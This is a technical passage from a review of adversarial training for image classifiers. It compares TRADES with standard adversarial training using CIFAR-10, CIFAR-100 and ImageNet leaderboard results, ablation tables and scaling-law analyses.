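Even where a trade-off exists, it may be small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, within any bounded region, the decision boundaries of the most robust and most accurate classifiers are at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ apart, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The theorem allows the classifier to be any function but requires the more likely label to change cleanly at the boundary. The alternating line doesn't contradict this, because the theorem keeps the distribution fixed as $\epsilon$ shrinks, whereas the intervals on the line shrink with $\epsilon$.

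The theorem also covers finite samples, but only very large ones. The number of examples must grow at least as fast as $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at the usual $\epsilon$, this exceeds $10^{6900}$. The theorem is evidence against an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy when $\epsilon$ is small, but it does not establish what a network can learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

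Experiments suggest that current methods lose more clean accuracy than necessary. *Robust Alignment* examined the training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify using less than a tenth of the perturbation budget. Giving these images much weaker perturbations during standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images removed much of the robustness. Waseda and colleagues' modified TRADES also suggests that some of the accuracy loss is avoidable, since it gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy at the same robustness.

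No method has yet eliminated the loss of clean accuracy at $8/255$. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, 4.0 for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model beat its baseline by 0.39 points, but the ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe that later ones have surpassed. Every $\ell_\infty$ model on CIFAR-10 was less accurate than its baseline, including those for which Bunzel had to use a baseline with a closely related architecture.

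### The version of the claim that survives

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is a theorem about some distributions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that on these distributions a classifier becomes accurate by combining many weak features, but every robust classifier has to ignore those features and accept lower accuracy. The trade-off arises when a permitted change to the input can alter the true label or overwrite the evidence for it.

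For photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, nobody has proved that the condition holds often enough to explain the loss of clean accuracy. The gains from extra data and modified training show that a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable, but it is still unknown whether all of it is. The main evidence that it is all avoidable is the distance between classes, which would look the same if photographs contained the weak features that Tsipras and colleagues described. A network that matched ordinary clean accuracy while keeping high robust accuracy at $8/255$ would settle the question for CIFAR-10.

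## TRADES compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.57 points over standard adversarial training. Researchers who later trained wide networks with both methods under similar settings found that TRADES raised robust accuracy by only one or two points and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. Most of the gain reported in 2019 seems to have come from stopping training early and from other settings unrelated to the loss.

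### The 2019 experiment

The comparison used a WideResNet-34-10, a perturbation budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.003. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues apparently did not train this baseline. Their appendix lists the networks they trained or tested from published weights, and attributes the other figures, including this one, to Athalye and colleagues' study of published defences. The borrowed baseline explains little of the gain, however, because TRADES also had higher robust accuracy than a WideResNet-34-10 that they trained by standard adversarial training for a separate test. That network scored 85.49% on clean images and 47.66% under the same PGD attack. With $\beta = 6$, TRADES had 8.95 points more robust accuracy and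 only 0.57 points less clean accuracy. With $\beta = 1$, it scored higher on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%.

The separate test used transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Against perturbations from an ordinary network, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ was 87.60% accurate, compared with 84.39% for the network from standard adversarial training. Against perturbations computed on each other, the TRADES network scored 70.14% and the standard adversarially trained network 66.00%. But the TRADES network was also 3.15 points more accurate on clean images, which accounts for most of its lead in both comparisons.

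Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that adds the cross-entropy on attacked images to the cross-entropy on clean ones. It resembles TRADES, except that its second term and its attack use the true label instead of the clean prediction. With the same architecture, batch size and learning rate, it scored 85.25% on clean images and 45.89% under PGD. This is the 2019 paper's best evidence that the KL term itself matters, since the two methods had nearly the same clean accuracy but TRADES scored 10.7 points higher under attack. No later matched comparison of TRADES with standard adversarial training found a gap close to that size, so the older method may have had some other disadvantage.

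PGD also overestimated the robustness of the TRADES network. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the released model keeps 53.08% accuracy, 3.5 points less than under 20-step PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD-DLR alone reduced accuracy to 53.10%.

A budget of 0.031 equals 7.9/255, slightly less than the usual 8/255. The difference has little effect. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that retrained TRADES networks averaged 54.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255.

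### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for too long had worsened the results of standard adversarial training. Ordinary networks usually improve or hold steady on test images as training continues, but adversarially trained networks reach their best robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. After that, they become more robust on the training images and less robust on new ones, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting.

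They trained networks with both methods on CIFAR-10 and followed the robust accuracy under PGD:

| | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The attack on the standard network was ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the TRADES figures come from a rerun of Zhang and colleagues' code, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The two methods are within a point of each other in both columns. But the best TRADES network is 7.3 points ahead of the standard network taken at the end of training, about three quarters of the gain reported in 2019. Zhang and colleagues had made essentially this comparison, because their code stopped training early and Mądry and colleagues' code did not.

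Rice and colleagues compared the released TRADES model with a network trained by standard adversarial training with early stopping. Under the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, the early-stopped network kept 57.7% accuracy, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Their own, slightly stronger version of PGD gave 56.8% for the early-stopped network and 55.0% for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent improvements on standard adversarial training.

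They chose the stopping point using test-set accuracy, which makes the result look better than it should. The effect is probably small, since choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images instead made the result only 0.2 points worse for an 18-layer residual network. They also describe the two architectures as the same, but their network was a WideResNet-28-10 and the TRADES network had 34 layers. If anything, this difference should have favoured TRADES. The two networks also differed in several training settings, which is a more serious problem.

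### Weight decay and other settings

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping could not fully explain Rice and colleagues' result. The TRADES code already stopped early: it cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Moreover, Rice and colleagues' standard networks were much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping. When Pang and colleagues compared the code, they found three further differences between TRADES and Rice and colleagues' standard training:

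- **Weight decay** pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero at every update. The TRADES code used a strength of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.
- **The start of the attack** was tiny Gaussian noise in TRADES, whereas Rice and colleagues chose a random point anywhere within the budget.
- **Batch normalization** during the attack used stored averages in TRADES (called "eval mode") and the statistics of the current batch in Rice and colleagues' code ("train mode").

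Such differences were common. Pang and colleagues found three different strengths of weight decay across 21 published training methods, which trained for between 30 and 300 epochs.

They retrained both methods with the same weight decay and batch-normalization mode. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network, weight decay, mode | Standard: clean | Standard: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | Robust gain |
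|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.0005, train | 82.52% | 48.51% | 80.23% | 48.96% | 0.45 |
| ResNet-18, 0.0005, eval | 83.48% | 48.75% | 81.45% | 49.06% | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 0.0002, train | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 0.0005, train | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 0.0005, eval | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% | 1.87 |
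| WideResNet-34-20, 0.0002, train | 86.73% | 49.03% | 84.50% | 51.18% | 2.15 |
| WideResNet-34-20, 0.0005, train | 86.97% | 53.26% | 85.87% | 54.22% | 0.96 |
| WideResNet-34-20, 0.0005, eval | 87.62% | 53.14% | 86.43% | 54.39% | 1.25 |

In all eight rows, TRADES is more robust, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and less accurate on clean images, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Pang and colleagues built on each method's released code, so smaller differences between the setups, such as where the attack starts, may remain. Most entries come from a single run. Five TRADES runs with the WideResNet-34-10 varied by only about 0.1 points under AutoAttack, so the robustness gains on wide networks are probably real. The gains on the ResNet-18 are too small to be sure of.

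Weight decay mattered more than the choice of loss. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on the WideResNet-34-10, in train mode, increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for standard adversarial training and 2.9 for TRADES. Under ten-step PGD, the increase for standard adversarial training was 4.5 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would not have noticed the difference in robustness. Networks with weaker weight decay begin to overfit sooner, but this does not fully explain the difference, because stronger weight decay still gave more robust networks when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began.

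These results also explain how Rice and colleagues could find standard training ahead. With the settings from each method's own code, standard training uses a weight decay of 0.0005 in train mode, and TRADES uses 0.0002 in eval mode. On the WideResNet-34-10, standard training then scores 56.60% under ten-step PGD and 52.19% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.58% and 51.54% for TRADES. Raising the weight decay for TRADES to 0.0005 puts it ahead under both attacks.

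The batch-normalization mode mainly affected clean accuracy. For standard adversarial training on six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. Because the TRADES code used eval mode and the standard code didn't, comparisons based on the released code understate how much clean accuracy TRADES loses relative to standard training. With the same weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES in eval mode is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images than standard training in train mode, but the difference is about two points when both use the same mode.

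Pang and colleagues' best settings for TRADES, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and eval mode, gave the following results:

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, released in 2019 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-34-10, retrained | 0.031 | 85.45% ± 0.09 | 54.28% ± 0.24 |
| WideResNet-34-10, retrained | 8/255 | 85.49% ± 0.24 | 53.94% ± 0.10 |
| WideResNet-34-20, retrained | 8/255 | 86.43% | 54.39% |

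At the time, the retrained networks were the most robust on the AutoAttack leaderboard among those that used no extra data, although their loss was the same as in 2019. Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES with the original weight decay of 0.0002. That network scored 51.85% at a budget of 0.031, more than a point below the released model with nominally the same settings. A one-point gap between two downloaded networks is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better than the other.

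### A comparison within one training pipeline

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained both methods in a single pipeline to avoid differences between codebases. They used a WideResNet-28-10, a budget of 8/255 and early stopping on held-out images for both losses. Their test attack combined two parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. They trained the networks once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

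Without extra data, standard adversarial training scored 84.85% on clean images and 50.80% under attack, and TRADES scored 82.74% and 51.91%. With extra data, standard training scored 90.93% and 58.41%, and TRADES 88.36% and 59.45%. Split into natural and boundary error, the results are:

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 only | 15.15% | 34.05% | 49.20% |
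| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 17.26% | 30.83% | 48.09% |
| Standard, with extra images | 9.07% | 32.52% | 41.59% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 11.64% | 28.91% | 40.55% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES lowered boundary error by 3.22 points but raised natural error by 2.11, so robust error fell by 1.11 points. In the 2019 comparison, natural error rose by about the same amount, 2.38 points, but boundary error fell by 11.95. About a quarter of the 3.22-point reduction occurred because TRADES classified fewer clean images correctly, which left fewer for the attack to change. The attack caused errors on 40.1% of the images that the network from standard adversarial training had classified correctly, and on 37.3% of those that TRADES had.

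Gowal and colleagues averaged ten runs of standard adversarial training, but for TRADES they trained two networks and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on held-out images. Robust accuracy varied by 0.23 points between the standard runs. With that much variation, keeping the better of two runs favours TRADES by only about 0.13 points on average, so it explains little of the gain in robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy is less certain, because clean accuracy varied by 1.20 points between the standard runs.

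TRADES outperformed standard adversarial training when both used early stopping. This result contrasts with Rice and colleagues' claim that standard adversarial training can match the best methods.

### How the gain compares with other changes

The same pipeline shows what other changes to standard adversarial training achieve. The table gives the effect of each on the WideResNet-28-10 without extra data, in percentage points:

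| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | −2.11 | +1.11 |
| Weight averaging | −0.23 | +1.41 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | −1.25 | +1.01 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | −1.54 | +0.88 |
| Larger network (WideResNet-34-20) | +2.47 | +2.11 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of sudden cuts | −0.95 | −3.31 |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

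$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\tau$ is close to 1 (0.999 in the table). The averaged copy is the one that classifies test images. It stays near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Without extra data, weight averaging gained slightly more robustness than TRADES and cost almost no clean accuracy. With extra data, it gained 0.73 points and TRADES gained 1.04. The two are compatible, and Gowal and colleagues used both in their final models.

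With a larger training budget of 9.6/255, standard adversarial training scored 83.60% on clean images and 51.81% under attack at 8/255. It was 0.86 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES without a larger budget, and only 0.10 points less robust. When Gowal and colleagues also trained TRADES with a larger budget, 8.8/255, it scored 82.93% on clean images and 52.80% under attack, which put it one point ahead in robust accuracy. With extra data, larger budgets made TRADES slightly less robust, and its lead was 0.7 points when each method used its best budget.

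### Separating the loss from the attack

Because the TRADES attack maximizes the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, these comparisons mix the effect of the loss with that of the attack. Gowal and colleagues tested each training loss with three attacks. The third maximizes the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. These are the results on CIFAR-10 alone, under their strong test attack at 8/255:

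| Training attack maximizes | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 83.01% | 52.76% | 1.96 |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% | 82.74% | 51.91% | 3.38 |
| Margin loss | 85.12% | 48.79% | 81.60% | 51.28% | 2.49 |

When both methods train with the same attack, the TRADES loss raises robust accuracy by two to three and a half points, compared with a difference of 1.11 points between the methods in their usual forms. With extra data, the gain is 0.57 points when the attack uses cross-entropy, 2.56 when it uses KL divergence and 2.64 when it uses the margin loss. These same-attack comparisons are the clearest evidence that the two-term loss improves robustness, though it lowers clean accuracy in every case.

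The KL attack, by contrast, seems to be a weak part of the method when data is limited. Using it in standard training raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27, as expected when training against a weaker attack. Replacing it with the cross-entropy attack in TRADES improved clean accuracy by 0.27 points and robust accuracy by 0.85. This may be because the unlucky random start described earlier sends the KL attack in the wrong direction. With extra data, however, TRADES was 0.47 points more robust with the KL attack than with the cross-entropy attack. Differences this small could change if Gowal and colleagues trained more networks.

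Training with the margin-loss attack produced signs of gradient masking. The network that used it in standard adversarial training had the highest score of the six under a 40-step PGD attack, 54.72%, but was among the least robust under the stronger test attack, at 48.79%. Its score fell by 5.9 points between the two attacks, compared with 3.2 for the corresponding TRADES network.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

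All these comparisons trained networks from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares the two losses in fine-tuning, which continues training a network already trained on a large dataset. The study covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters and six small image datasets, including photographs of flowers, aircraft and pets but not CIFAR-10. Training used the same attack for both losses, ten steps of APGD on the cross-entropy with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, so the comparison isolates the training loss better than most. The researchers also tuned the training settings separately for each combination of network, loss and dataset.

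They tested each fine-tuned network on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 2 in $\ell_2$ and 75 in $\ell_1$. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Each of the five tests on each of the six datasets ranks the 80 combinations of network and loss, which gives 30 rankings. A combination gets a higher overall score the better it places in each ranking.

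When the researchers fine-tuned all of a network's weights for 50 epochs, TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training. They list the three best combinations for each network size (small, medium and large), and eight of the nine used TRADES. Its advantage grew with network size. The advantage was clear for convolutional networks and for hybrids that add attention layers, but networks built on attention alone did about equally well with either loss. TRADES needs more memory because it stores the results of two passes through the network.

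These rankings support the direction of the CIFAR-10 results but are weak evidence for the size of the gain. They combine clean accuracy with four kinds of robustness, and the study used $\beta = 1$. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES with that weight was more accurate on clean images than standard adversarial training, so part of its advantage in the rankings may come from clean accuracy.

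Five of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet with standard adversarial training. On five of the six datasets, the best result from this group came from switching to the TRADES loss for fine-tuning. Averaged over the whole group, however, switching made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that changing the loss between the two stages can help, but every switch was to TRADES, so the benefit could equally come from TRADES itself.

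## TRADES on the CIFAR and ImageNet leaderboards

RobustBench lists each model's architecture, data and scores but not its training loss, though the papers behind the models report it. According to these papers, the main CIFAR-10 record-holders from 2019 to 2024 all used TRADES, and the leading CIFAR-100 models used the same recipe. For ImageNet, the leaderboard gives no evidence that TRADES is the default.

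A high rank also depends on much more than the loss. In the October 2024 version of the RobustBench README, the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019 ranks 64th of 75 robust CIFAR-10 models, with 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top-ranked model, which was also trained with TRADES, has 73.71%.

### The line of CIFAR-10 records

In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. TRADES was a core component of their method, and their WideResNet-28-10 reached 59.53%. Gowal and colleagues reproduced this result to within 0.02 points under the same attack by training the same kind of network with TRADES in their own pipeline.

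Gowal and colleagues set the next big record in October 2020, at 65.88% (RobustBench lists 65.87%). They kept TRADES and the extra images, added weight averaging, changed the activation function and used a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Without extra images, the same approach reached 57.20%, compared with a previous best of 53.74%.

Two papers in 2021 used more training images and kept the TRADES loss. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues combined the extra real images with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, and reached 66.56%. They also trained on images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing it step by step. Later that year, Gowal's group used 100 million generated images and no extra real ones, and reached 66.10%.

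Wang and colleagues switched to a better diffusion model in 2023. With 50 million generated images and TRADES at $\beta = 5$, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%. ShengYun Peng and colleagues then changed the network's internal layout and reached 71.07% with the same number of images and epochs. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million generated images, again at $\beta = 5$, and reached 73.71%.

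The identity from the start of the theory splits each record into its two errors:

| Model | Network | Extra images | Natural error | Boundary error | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 15.08% | 31.84% | 53.08% |
| Carmon, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 10.31% | 30.16% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 real | 8.90% | 25.23% | 65.87% |
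| Rebuffi, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 7.77% | 25.67% | 66.56% |
| Gowal, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 11.26% | 22.64% | 66.10% |
| Wang, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 6.75% | 22.56% | 70.69% |
| Peng, 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 6.73% | 22.20% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 6.32% | 19.97% | 73.71% |

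Robust error is 14.2 points lower for Bartoldson's model than for Carmon's. Boundary error accounts for 10.2 of those points and natural error for 4.0. AutoAttack caused errors on 33.6% of the images that Carmon's model had classified correctly and 21.3% of those that Bartoldson's had. The two models from 2021 have nearly the same robust error, but the one trained on extra real images has lower natural error, and the one trained on generated images has lower boundary error.

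### What raised the scores

All these models used TRADES, so the choice of loss can't explain why the later ones are better. It may explain why all of them score a point or two higher than they would have with standard adversarial training, if the results of the matched comparisons also hold for larger networks and datasets.

Gowal and colleagues' record is the easiest to take apart. It beat Carmon's by 6.35 points. With a network of the same size, the gain was 3.27 points, so the larger network supplied the other 3.08. They also measured several of the changes one at a time on a WideResNet-28-10 with extra images:

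- Weight averaging added 0.73 points.
- Replacing the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with a smooth one called SiLU added 1.13 points. Other smooth functions did not help consistently, so smoothness alone is not the reason.
- Drawing 70% of each batch from the extra images, instead of 50%, added 0.95 points.

These add up to 2.81 points, not far from the 3.27, although gains measured separately need not add up when combined.

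The choice of extra images mattered about as much as the loss. Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select and label a new set of 500,000 images, which raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points, compared with 1.04 for the switch to TRADES. Robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 of the newly selected images to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million, probably because the later additions resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less.

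Diffusion models removed that limit, since they can generate unlimited images of the right classes. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million images from the 2021 generator, and 67.31% with only 20 million from the 2023 one. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so better images may not explain the whole gain. Within the 2023 recipe, going from 1 million images and 800 epochs to 20 million images and 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy by 3.35 points.

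Changing the loss improved robustness much less at this level. Jiequan Cui and colleagues replaced the KL term in Wang's recipe with a modified one of the kind described earlier. On the same network, this raised the RobustBench score from 67.31% to 67.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.77% to 39.18% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.27 points on CIFAR-100.

The ranking also depends on the attack. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list results for the same $\ell_\infty$-trained networks under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5. Peng's network beat Wang's by 0.38 points under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but scored 1.07 points lower under the $\ell_2$ attack (68.71% against 69.78%).

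### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could take this approach. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, whose Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) ranged from 35.54 (poor) to 1.65 (very good). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They then fitted formulas that use network size, number of images and FID to predict a network's loss under attack.

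One method uses only the best result for each amount of computation. With good images, the best network size grew roughly as computation to the power 0.56, and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.43. With 100 times more computation, the network should therefore be about 13 times larger and the number of images about 7 times larger. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little.

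A second method covers all the datasets with one formula. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, it can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. It depends on image quality, and with perfect images it equals $E$.

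These fits showed that Wang's record model was too large for the amount of data it saw. By rebalancing model size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training computation. With the same computation, a network a third of the size scored about a point higher. Their 73.71% model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train.

When they converted the predicted losses into accuracies, the curve for perfect images levelled off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for their best model. In their study of human judgments, described earlier, people were also about 90% accurate on attacked images.

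It seems safe to conclude that gaining robustness by scaling this recipe takes a very large amount of computation. The plateau is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on two datasets kept out of the fit, but both had FIDs within the range of the others, so the test provides little evidence for a prediction about perfect images and a billion times more computation.

The formula also predicts only the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, and all the networks were WideResNets, so a different loss or architecture could have a different floor. There is already some evidence that architecture matters. Juntao Wu and colleagues (2025) used Wang's recipe to train a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. With the same 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, it scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16,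 and was 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires better training algorithms and architectures.

### CIFAR-10 results after the 2024 record

Only one later method has reported a higher score than 73.71%, and its lead is doubtful. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, did not train a new network. They took Bartoldson's, froze its weights and inserted an extra operation before every activation function. The operation works on each channel, which is one of the many feature maps inside a layer. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, it maps a value $a$ to

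$$a \mapsto \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with one setting of $\alpha$ for the whole network. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

In the RobustBench README, this model scores only 73.10%, lower than the network it was built on. The same is true of all six MeanSparse models in the README's CIFAR and ImageNet tables under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The README doesn't explain the lower scores. They may come from a stronger attack, and the design of MeanSparse gives some reason to suspect gradient masking. Its operation is flat near the mean, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues applied it after training because it would block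 the training signal, and it would block an attacker's gradient in the same way. If a stronger attack explains the lower scores, MeanSparse adds no robustness and Bartoldson's record stands.

Bunzel still used 75.28% in July 2026, and noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to more recent work. Huang and colleagues' own result of 72.03% is the best later one in their comparison. They trained a vision transformer on 50 million generated images, a sixth of the number Bartoldson and colleagues used.

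Huang and colleagues keep the TRADES loss and add a term that uses the diffusion model a second time. While a diffusion model removes noise from an image, its inner layers represent what the image contains. The new term rewards the classifier when its own representation of the attacked image, passed through a small adapter network, points in the same direction as the diffusion model's representation of the original:

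$$\text{TRADES loss} - 1.2 \cdot \cos\left(h(x'),\, d(x)\right)$$

where $h(x')$ is the adapted representation from the classifier and $d(x)$ the one from the diffusion model. The diffusion model stays fixed and plays no part once training ends.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, Wang's recipe | 7.56% | 25.13% | 67.31% |
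| with the added term | 6.83% | 25.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer, Wang's recipe | 5.65% | 23.04% | 71.31% |
| with the added term | 4.87% | 23.10% | 72.03% |

For both networks, the whole gain in robust accuracy comes from lower natural error, while boundary error rises slightly. The extra term seems to help the network classify more images correctly without making its correct predictions harder to overturn. The gain is still real, since both clean and robust accuracy rise, but robust accuracy alone would not show its source.

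The source of the representations matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million generated images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the plain recipe's 63.35%. On ImageNet, they also tried representations from the pretrained networks DINOv3, MAE and CLIP. Training collapsed within a few epochs with all three, even when they reduced the weight of the term from 1.2 to 0.1.

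### CIFAR-100

The top CIFAR-100 entries mostly follow the CIFAR-10 pattern, with lower scores. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues raised the record from 28.42% to 36.88% with extra images, and from 18.95% to 30.03% without them, using the same settings and TRADES loss as on CIFAR-10. In the October 2024 README, Wang's WideResNet-70-16 ranks first with 42.66%.

The four models ranked below it are the MeanSparse version of the same network, Cui's model with the modified KL term, a smaller network from Wang's paper, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS has an accuracy of 41.80% under attack and 83.08% on clean images, the latter almost eight points higher than Wang's. The other four models in the top five are all based on TRADES or a close variant of it.

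Both errors are much larger with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 than with the ten of CIFAR-10. Wang's CIFAR-100 network has a natural error of 24.78% and a boundary error of 32.56%. The attack makes the network misclassify 43% of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly, compared with 24% for his CIFAR-10 network of the same size.

### ImageNet

TRADES had its first success in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Attackers could see only the label that a model returned, not its probabilities or gradients, and searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that would make the model misclassify it. The organizers ranked models by the size of that change. Zhang and colleagues' entry came first, with a mean change 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

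The result is good evidence that the approach worked against attackers its designers did not control. Because the entries also differed in their networks and training, it is only weak evidence about the loss. The 11.41% also cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, which is what later leaderboards report.

For full ImageNet, the README lists 29 robust models, led by two versions of Swin-L, a large vision transformer. One comes from MIMIR, a method that first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of images, and scores 59.68%. The other, from a 2023 benchmarking study by Liu and colleagues, scores 59.56%. RobustBench uses 5,000 test images for ImageNet, so the two scores differ by six images.

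Architecture and size clearly explain much of the ranking. Naman Singh and colleagues (2023) trained four sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers:

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 52.42% |
| ConvNeXt, base | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 57.70% |

A ResNet-50 from 2020, the older standard network, scores 34.96%, which is 14.5 points below even the tiny ConvNeXt. No matched comparison of TRADES with standard adversarial training has found a gap near that size, so one could learn little about the two losses from these rankings even if every entry listed the loss it used.

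Both losses are in use on ImageNet. The five robust ImageNet networks that *A Guide to Robust Generalization* took as starting points for fine-tuning came from standard adversarial training. Huang and colleagues, on the other hand, use TRADES with $\beta = 10$ and a three-step attack, and describe this as common. They start from networks that DINOv3 had already trained on other images without labels, then fine-tune them for 100 epochs:

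| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base: TRADES | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| with 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| with the diffusion term as well | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| Vision transformer, base: TRADES | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| with 4 million generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% |
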